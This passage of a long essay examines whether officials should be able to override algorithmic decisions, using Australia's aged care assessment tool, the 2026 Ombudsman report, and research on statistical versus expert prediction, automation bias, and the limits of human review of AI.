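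The scope of a review also determines which mistakes it can correct. If an assessor entered a wrong answer, another official can correct it and get a different level. But if every answer is right and the formula gives too little weight to, say, a risk of wandering at night, an official who applies the same formula will repeat the mistake. A low success rate for reviews could therefore mean that the formula is good, or only that reviewers have no power to depart from it.

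The department could learn more by picking a few hundred assessments at random and asking experienced clinicians to set a level for each person without seeing the tool's result. Two clinicians would have to judge each case, because clinicians often disagree. The sample would at least include people who got too much and people who never complained.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

Anderson began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. Critics objected at the time that he would examine the complaints and not the algorithm, as HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported. His report, published on 26 October 2026, covered much more than individual complaints. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace an automated result, even one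 they judged clinically inappropriate.

Anderson was just as critical of how the department had prepared the system. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department hadn't understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and perhaps still didn't. The department had cited its trials and consultations, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and the legislation.

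The department also failed to verify that all assessors had the clinical qualifications their work required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of The Guardian's coverage. This weakens the government's defence, because if a fair result depends on skilled people entering good answers, the department needs to know that those people are skilled.

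The report also returns to the Robodebt Royal Commission, which had recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms. The Commission had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation and said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless it became more transparent. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but he thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

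As EconoTimes notes, his investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Nor did it establish how often people got the wrong result. According to Orange City Life, he believes many outcomes were inappropriate. If so, that view must rest on complaints and similar evidence, which have the same weakness as appeals. The investigation supports the conclusion that nobody had the power to correct a bad result, but an independent clinical evaluation would be needed to determine whether bad results are common.

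### Proposals to give assessors their discretion back

The most important of Anderson's 10 recommendations is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when the tool's outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Assessors will then be able to refer to the department any result they think is wrong. UA.News reports that the government announced the plan in July, while Social Mag gives the date as 16 October. Anderson welcomed the route but doubted that it would be enough.

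A referral route would keep decisions fairly uniform, because a small group of officials would see all the exceptions. But those officials would not have met the applicant, and they may have a lot to read. If assessors referred just 1% of the 130,000 cases in a quarter, the group would receive 1,300 files. An override by the delegate is faster, but the department would then have to compare delegates to find out whether some are much more generous than the rest.

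By June 2026, Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had introduced a bill that would let assessors vary the aged care assessment tool's result on clinical grounds. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to describe the tool's part in the result and let anyone assessed since the programme began ask for a new assessment. A campaigner's Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed a bill of this kind and that the government is blocking it.

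*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The tool is unlikely to be the only cause. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws alongside long waits for services, rising prices and the payments that older people must make themselves. An override would do little about the waits, prices or payments. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027.

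## The argument for letting the tool decide

Whether Australian home care assessors should be free to change a calculated level depends largely on whether their changes would improve the results. Researchers have compared experts with fixed rules since the 1920s, and most of their findings favour the rules. Those findings support a serious argument for letting the tool decide:

1. Given the same information, a fixed rule predicts at least as well as an expert.
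2. What the rule predicts is what the decision is really about.
3. When people override the rule, they make the results worse on average.
4. Accuracy and consistency are worth more than anything else that human discretion adds.

If all four premises are true, an institution that lets officials depart from the rule is choosing to make more mistakes about the people who depend on it.

### Rules against experts with the same information

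One of the first comparisons concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used 21 factors, such as age, offence and whether they had ever held a job, to score men who had appeared before the Illinois Parole Board. He counted each factor as 0 or 1 and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares Burgess's rule with two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the rule. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the rule. The rule therefore barely beat the more accurate psychiatrist on the first kind of prediction and tied with the more accurate one on the second,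 but it had to classify everybody, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing experts' predictions with statistical ones in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). There were about 20 by then, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Meehl limited his question to cases where the outcome was one of a short list and the expert and the formula worked from the same data. The expert could help supply that data, for example by recording a patient's facial expressions.

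Later reviews found the same pattern, with experts often matching the rules but seldom beating them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the rules were clearly better than the experts in 46% of the 136 predictions, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covering 48 predictions, put the shares at 52%, 38% and 10%.

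The rules need not be sophisticated. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study in which 43 loan officers tried to pick out the 30 firms, from a list of 60, that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers had five financial ratios for each firm, which they had asked for themselves, and they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% correctly, and that only nine of the 43 officers did better. (He seems to have picked this ratio after the results were known, which flatters it.)

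Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula did predict survival, but it depended on the features that the same doctors had recorded.

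Recht adds a mathematical reason. Suppose 100 applicants for supported housing have identical records, and 70 of them will end up in hospital if the town refuses them. An officer who sees only those records can't tell the 70 from the 30. If he predicts hospital for a share *q* of them, he will be right, on average, 70*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 40*q* times. A rule that predicts hospital for everybody has *q* = 1 and is right 70 times. An officer who predicts it for 70 of the 100, which sounds more realistic, is right only about 58 times.

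When a person and a rule have the same information and are scored on averages, then, the best possible rule does at least as well as the person. Real rules can fall short of the best one because the future may not resemble the past and developers may have too few old cases to learn from. Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases for each input before calculated weights do better than equal weights.

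### Open-ended problems

Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Language models have made this less true. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with a short description of a patient, chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and then named the disease. The 21 doctors were right 20% of the time on average, and the system 80%.

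The comparison disadvantaged the doctors, who had to work without colleagues or textbooks. The cases also came from a journal, which selects puzzling ones that a general practitioner would normally refer to a specialist, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary patients. Still, the system chose what information to gather as well as how to combine it, and Dawes had reserved the first task for people.

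### What the prediction is for

All these comparisons assume that the target is the right one to predict, so they can't establish the second premise, which is about the purpose of a decision. The American hospital tool, for example, would have chosen the wrong patients no matter how well it predicted their costs.

Dawes concedes that researchers usually test predictions of short-term results, such as first-year grades. A university might care more about who will flourish professionally, but it would have to define flourishing and then wait at least 20 years to measure it. Dawes replies that nobody has shown experts to be better at predicting distant outcomes, which are harder for everyone to predict. This is a good answer to someone who trusts an interviewer's hunch, but it doesn't help a university decide whether grades are the right outcome to predict.

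People can sometimes agree openly on what a decision should achieve, then use arithmetic to choose an option. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought its own ballistics experts. Dawes recounts that the researchers Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three aims. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim mattered, the researchers weighted them equally, and found a bullet with more stopping power than the one in use that was also less likely to cause injury. The city council accepted it.

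The example is favourable because all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. With housing or home care, different weights put different people at the top, as they did for the two home-help applicants. A town that can't defend its weights should not treat the total as final, however accurately its staff measure the inputs.

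### What happens when people override

Hiring offers some of the best evidence on overrides, because employers can see how their choices turn out. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The firms introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare places with the test to those that didn't have it yet. An earlier version of the paper covers 131 locations and reports that testing made workers stay in the job about 15% longer.

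Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Some firms might welcome this because managers meet the applicants, but *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, points out that managers may also have poor judgement, or preferences that differ from the firm's. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average.

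A manager might accept a shorter stay from someone who works faster, so time in the job may not fully measure how good a hire was. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this trade-off where firms recorded output per hour and found no sign of it. Their result doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, since a manager with bad overall results may have made some good exceptions.

Bail decisions are harder to study because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to deal with this problem. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the overrides by that 90% were no better than random ones.

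Because some judges override the algorithm successfully, a blanket ban on overrides seems crude. These judges appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. A court could let only judges who override well keep that power, but it would need a long record for each judge, and defendants might reasonably object to a right that depends on which judge they get.

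#### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and compared a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The combination usually did better than the person alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This loss was small but real, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains.

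When people outperformed the AI system, combining the two tended to beat either alone, but when the system outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse. These experiments used systems that are now old, so the average loss may not apply to current ones. If newer systems outperform people on more tasks, this pattern suggests that human involvement will do harm more often, but that is an extrapolation.

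Later work in clinics is more encouraging about teams of clinicians and AI. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. This is good evidence for giving clinicians the tool, but because the study had no group in which the AI decided alone, it doesn't show whether clinicians' departures from the tool's advice helped.

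### Broken legs and faulty scores

Meehl himself gave the classic example of a justified override. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anybody who knows about the leg should ignore the table, even though it is accurate.

Ruth Calder's four emergency visits are a broken leg in this sense. The officer who reads the hospital's letter has a decisive fact that the town's software lacks, so the comparisons in which expert and rule had the same data don't apply to him. Even if the first premise is true, it gives the town no reason to stop him from acting on the letter.

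Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but insisted on counting how often they are right. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer finds 20 real broken legs and corrects them all. He also overrides the tool in 60 cases where he only imagines a broken leg, and in about 55 of those the tool was right. He has fixed 25 errors and made 55 new ones, so 870 results are correct. If he had imagined only 20 broken legs, he would have fixed 22 errors and made about 18 new ones, leaving 904 correct results.

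When a decision is yes-or-no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. Often, though, one kind is worse. If wrongly refusing someone does *c* times as much harm as wrongly accepting someone, overriding a refusal is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4, a reviewer needs to be right in only slightly more than one case in five. An average that counts all errors alike could therefore make a reviewer look worse than the tool even when the overrides do more good than harm.

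Evidence from real casework suggests that staff can notice when a score is wrong. Allegheny County uses a tool that rates the risk to children when someone phones its child-welfare hotline. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

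The workers had other information about the family, including what the caller had said, and they evidently used it. The study measured whether they followed the score, not what happened to the children, so it can't show that their overrides were right on balance. But if overrides had been banned, every wrong score would have taken effect while the fault lasted.

These studies support the third premise for routine cases in which the tool works as intended and the reviewer has little information that the tool lacks, but not for cases where data are missing or the software has a fault. An institution could allow an override only when the reviewer names a specific fact that the tool didn't use. Calder's officer could then write "four emergency visits, see the hospital's letter", but a manager who only had a good feeling about an applicant couldn't override the tool. The institution could also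 count how often each kind of fact turns out to justify an exception, and add those that often do to the rule.

### The claim to be considered as an individual

Many people think that a decision based on a formula wrongs them even when it is accurate. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this objection in a 1942 passage that Recht quotes. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life.

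The statistician Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients either. The officer who says he judges Calder as an individual is also comparing her with people he remembers, and his memory is a smaller and less orderly collection of cases than the town's database.

Dawes describes a young woman who complained that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview, and asked how it could know what she was like. He answers that it couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. Her average grade summed up three and a half years of work, which he thinks is a fairer basis than half an hour of conversation. He adds that if the university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score who might have had an equally impressive talent, had anyone looked.

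This is a strong point where places are scarce. If Calder gets a flat because her officer took an interest in her, another applicant loses it, perhaps one whose officer was in a hurry. But it counts against exceptions that depend on luck, and much less against a general right to present facts. The town could ask every applicant about hospital visits outside the area.

The claim might mean that somebody should hear the facts that make a person's case different, or that somebody should weigh those facts by intuition. Dawes's evidence undermines only the second reading. A fixed rule can take account of such facts only if its designers foresaw them, and people's lives contain many that nobody foresaw.

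Ignoring such people also barely lowers an institution's average score. If one applicant in 10,000 has a situation that no input describes, getting her case right raises the accuracy rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. A manager who looks only at accuracy has almost no reason to pay an official to listen to her. Recht observes of the whole debate that agreeing to judge decisions by averages nearly guarantees that the statistical rule will win. Someone who thinks each applicant is owed a hearing can accept every number in the studies and still reject the fourth premise.

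### One error repeated for everyone

Even if a shared tool makes no more mistakes than a group of officials, it can also concentrate them on the same people. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to the same three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the banks' mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about one person in the 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the banks use the same tool and the same data, all three will refuse the same 100 people.

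Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so the difference would not show up in any bank's own accuracy figures. Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. It is a drawback of replacement, because an applicant who meets an unfair official can hope for a better one next time. Real officials are less independent than the example assumes, since people who share a prejudice make the same mistakes about the same applicants, so the true figure for human lenders would be between one and 100.

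Defenders of the tool can reply that if officials decide instead, they may not all make the same error, but the outcome will depend on which official handles the case, which makes decisions less accurate as well as less fair. The evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment that psychologists have repeated several times. They estimate from an expert's past judgements how much weight the expert seems to give each input, then apply those weights mechanically to the same cases. Dawes reports that the mechanical version is usually more accurate than the expert.

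He and Corrigan then tried rules with random weights, fixing only whether each input counted for or against. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | Judges | Rules copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
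| Students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The copies contain nothing that the judges didn't already use, so their advantage must come largely from applying the same weights every time. Random weights do about as well as the copies, which suggests that the judges' own weights had no special wisdom in them. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 students. None of the correlations is high either, so even the best of these rules leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.)

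Inconsistency is therefore a poor reason to keep officials in charge, but an independent review of a refusal is still worth having. An institution can provide one without bringing back that inconsistency, for example by having a different tool, or a person who hasn't seen the first result, decide the appeal. This works only if the review uses different data, because two tools with the same gap in their records will make the same mistake about Calder.

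### When a tool is clearly better than people

Some researchers who study how people supervise machines have concluded, rather reluctantly, that a tool should not take over a high-stakes decision unless it is significantly better at it than people are. They reason that supervisors relax as a tool becomes more reliable. A tool that is often wrong keeps them alert, and one that is almost never wrong does little harm when they stop checking. Tools in between are dangerous because people trust them even though they still make enough mistakes to need watching.

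The condition is easier to meet if an institution limits what the tool may do. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, planned a system that could accept claims but not decline them. Staff would deal with the rest. A mistake by the software would then cost the corporation money or delay a claimant, but would not by itself deprive anyone of compensation. Calder's town couldn't copy this entirely, because giving a flat to one applicant means another can't have it.

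Before a tool is allowed to refuse people, someone has to show that it makes better decisions than the alternatives. Comparing it with a single tired official would be too easy a test, since many institutions use several people in turn. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a parole process in Pennsylvania with four steps, which started with a recommendation from prison staff and passed through a case analyst and an interviewer. A fair test would compare the tool with the whole procedure, and also with officials who have the tool's score as advice, which is usually the realistic alternative.

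The outcomes are also hard to observe. Calder's score predicts what will happen to an applicant who stays unhoused. Once the town gives someone a flat, it can't find out whether they would have gone to hospital without one. If officers override refusals for the people they are most worried about, the people who remain unhoused are no longer a fair sample. When there are too few flats for all the applicants whom the tool and the officers rate as equally needy, the town could learn more by drawing lots among them.

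A convincing test needs many cases too. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and officials are right 85% of the time, and each decides a separate random set of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 700 cases on each side. To detect the same difference within a group that makes up 5% of applicants, they would need about 14,000 on each side, unless they deliberately included more of that group.

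Few towns will have that many cases, and people may assume that somebody else has tested the tool. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, reported in 2018 that a risk-assessment system in Washington, D.C. had been in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. It blamed the delay on a long-standing assumption that the system had been rigorously validated. No realistic test will show that the tool is better for applicants with unusual circumstances, so an institution that takes the condition seriously has to keep somebody who can decide their cases.

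## Whether human reviewers catch a tool's errors

An official who can decide unusual cases is useful only if they notice which cases the tool got wrong. Students in flight simulators, experienced radiologists and police officers have all followed a tool's wrong output despite having better evidence in front of them. In some recent studies, though, specialists caught most of a tool's mistakes, so whether reviewers catch a mistake depends largely on what kind it is and how hard it is to check.

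### Automation bias, anchoring, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow its recommendation. Ruth Calder's housing officer makes an omission error if he never asks about hospital visits because the software reported no missing data. He makes a commission error if he reads the hospital's letter and refuses her anyway because the score is 6.

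Anchoring is the influence that the first figure a person sees has on their own judgement. An officer who would have rated Calder's need at 8 may see the tool's score of 6, read the whole file and settle on 7, so the score affects his rating even though he checked the file. Complacency is a loss of attention in people who monitor a system that rarely fails, and it can begin long before the system makes a mistake.

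Some failures to catch errors involve no bias. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, while an officer working alone is right in 80 and can't tell which five the tool got wrong. The officer will do best by accepting every result, so trusting the tool is reasonable even though he will let five errors through. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the word "over-reliance" because it implies that the person is at fault, which leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures that don't address all the causes.

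A simple count of missed errors therefore exaggerates automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. People judge a case, then see the tool's output, and the researchers count how often someone gives up a correct judgement for a wrong output. (The measure may understate the problem in ordinary work, because judging first is also one of the remedies for it.)

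### Students, radiologists and recruiters

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students had to track a target, watch four gauges and press a button at certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, silent on six and wrong on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

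Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow it because of an inflated view of its accuracy.

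In the NASA figures, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, and those without it gave 83.68. According to the published abstract, people without the aid did better, but in these figures that is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those events and about 11 more on the 88 it handled properly. If the aid had failed twice as often and the students had behaved in the same way, they would have done better without it.

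#### Mammograms

Radiologists have the same difficulty in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, 2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

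| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that experience helped, but the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared accuracy with right and wrong suggestions but had no comparison without suggestions, so some of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. The AI system was also simulated, with more errors than a hospital would probably accept.

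Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme to examine 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed 14 cancers. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. With the tool, readers also looked at fewer points per second in the images of these cancers.

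But when the tool raised a false alarm, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled for tests without AI, but only two with it. The tool had marked three areas in her images but gave none a suspicion score above 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms.

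Nearly half of the 60 cases were ones the tool got wrong, so the study can't show whether the tool helps in ordinary screening. A 2025 study described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* suggests that AI can help. It found that AI made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer and drew their attention to suspicious areas. A tool that usually directs people to the right place can improve their average accuracy and still make them worse at finding what it misses, as happened with Skitka's students.

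#### Job applications

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied recruitment, where no test like a biopsy can confirm the right answer. Participants chose whom to consider for a job using a dashboard that summarised applicants' data and recommended some applicants. Some participants received only general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard condensed the data.

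Participants who checked more of the underlying information chose more suitable applicants. Those who knew about possible errors checked more, but those who knew they were responsible did not check more, which surprised the researchers. Participants with highly condensed data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that showed it.

Kupfer and colleagues recommend warning reviewers about errors and giving them less condensed data. The warnings have better support. A condensed page takes less time to read however carefully someone reads it, so spending less time on it isn't clear evidence of carelessness. The correlation between checking and good choices could also partly reflect conscientious people doing both.

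### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer who catches most of a tool's errors can still increase the total number of errors by reversing correct decisions. Suppose a town's tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which removes 30, but also reverses 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 47.5 errors on average. The town ends up with an average of 67.5 wrong decisions instead of 50.

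The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if he wrongly reverses fewer than 30 of the 950 correct results, or about 3.2%. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if *f* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct results he reverses. The next table keeps *c* at 60% and varies only *e*.

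| Wrong results per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer removes | Correct results he could spoil | Review helps only if he wrongly reverses fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 800 | 15% |
| 50 | 30 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 990 | 0.6% |

The more accurate the tool, the fewer correct decisions a reviewer can wrongly reverse before the review does more harm than good. That limit is higher when a missed error does more harm than a wrongful reversal.

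People can lose more accuracy by overriding correct advice than they gain by catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Given how many errors they caught, they could have rejected only about 13% of the correct advice without doing worse than the AI alone. They ended up right in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

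These results show why an assessment of reviewers should count the errors they add as well as those they catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* sets out three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, which at its best means the person and the system together do better than either alone. The reviewer who catches 30 errors and adds 47.5 detects errors but does not achieve synergy.

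### Whether explanations help

Most of the evidence suggests that reviewers don't catch more errors when a tool gives reasons for its recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one experiment, the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

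*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole in which explanations had little effect on how often participants agreed with the AI. They agreed in 58.85% of cases without explanations and 56.61% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison counted agreement whether or not the AI was right, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone spot a mistake. The explanations did make decisions fairer, so they may be worth having for that reason.

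Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how easily the reviewer can check it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If Calder's score came with the line "no emergency visits in the past year", her officer could check that with one phone call. A chart of how 40 features combined to produce a 6 would give him more to read but nothing he could check.

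### Seconds per case

Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign that reviewers aren't checking is often how little time they spend. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests Cigna would pay for and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

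Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple matching, not AI, and covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead without deciding whether the doctors had reviewed the claims properly.

In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its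 rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Published evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

A short review time doesn't by itself prove that nobody exercised judgement, because it also depends on what the reviewer could check in that time. The mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study took a median of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing, and radiologists can make a real assessment in that time because everything they need is in the images. A glance may show that a person is a man, but not whether he is a militant. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors' signatures added nothing to the software's result.

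### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at the task they are supposed to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had started to use AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. They compared procedures from before and after its introduction, all done without AI. The doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

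A fall of six percentage points in so short a time is worrying and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not how well they corrected the software. The two skills overlap when the software misses a growth, because the doctor must then find it unaided.

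*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that people struggle to oversee AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. An agent can produce plans, actions and written reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. Users get tired of approving and stop paying attention. Because they no longer do the task themselves, they also lose the knowledge they would need to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, since a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the moment when it fails.

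Mitchell and colleagues add that ineffective oversight can reinforce itself. Developers often train language models on people's feedback, so if reviewers carelessly approve bad work, the next version of an agent could learn to repeat it.

Each step is plausible, but the argument is still partly a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues draw on self-reports from programmers and on studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and describe some of this evidence as initial. A better study would follow the same supervisors for a year and regularly test whether they catch planted errors. It would also need a comparison group who did the work themselves, since people's skills can change for other reasons.

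### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 rest on the assumption that people can protect the public from a tool's mistakes.

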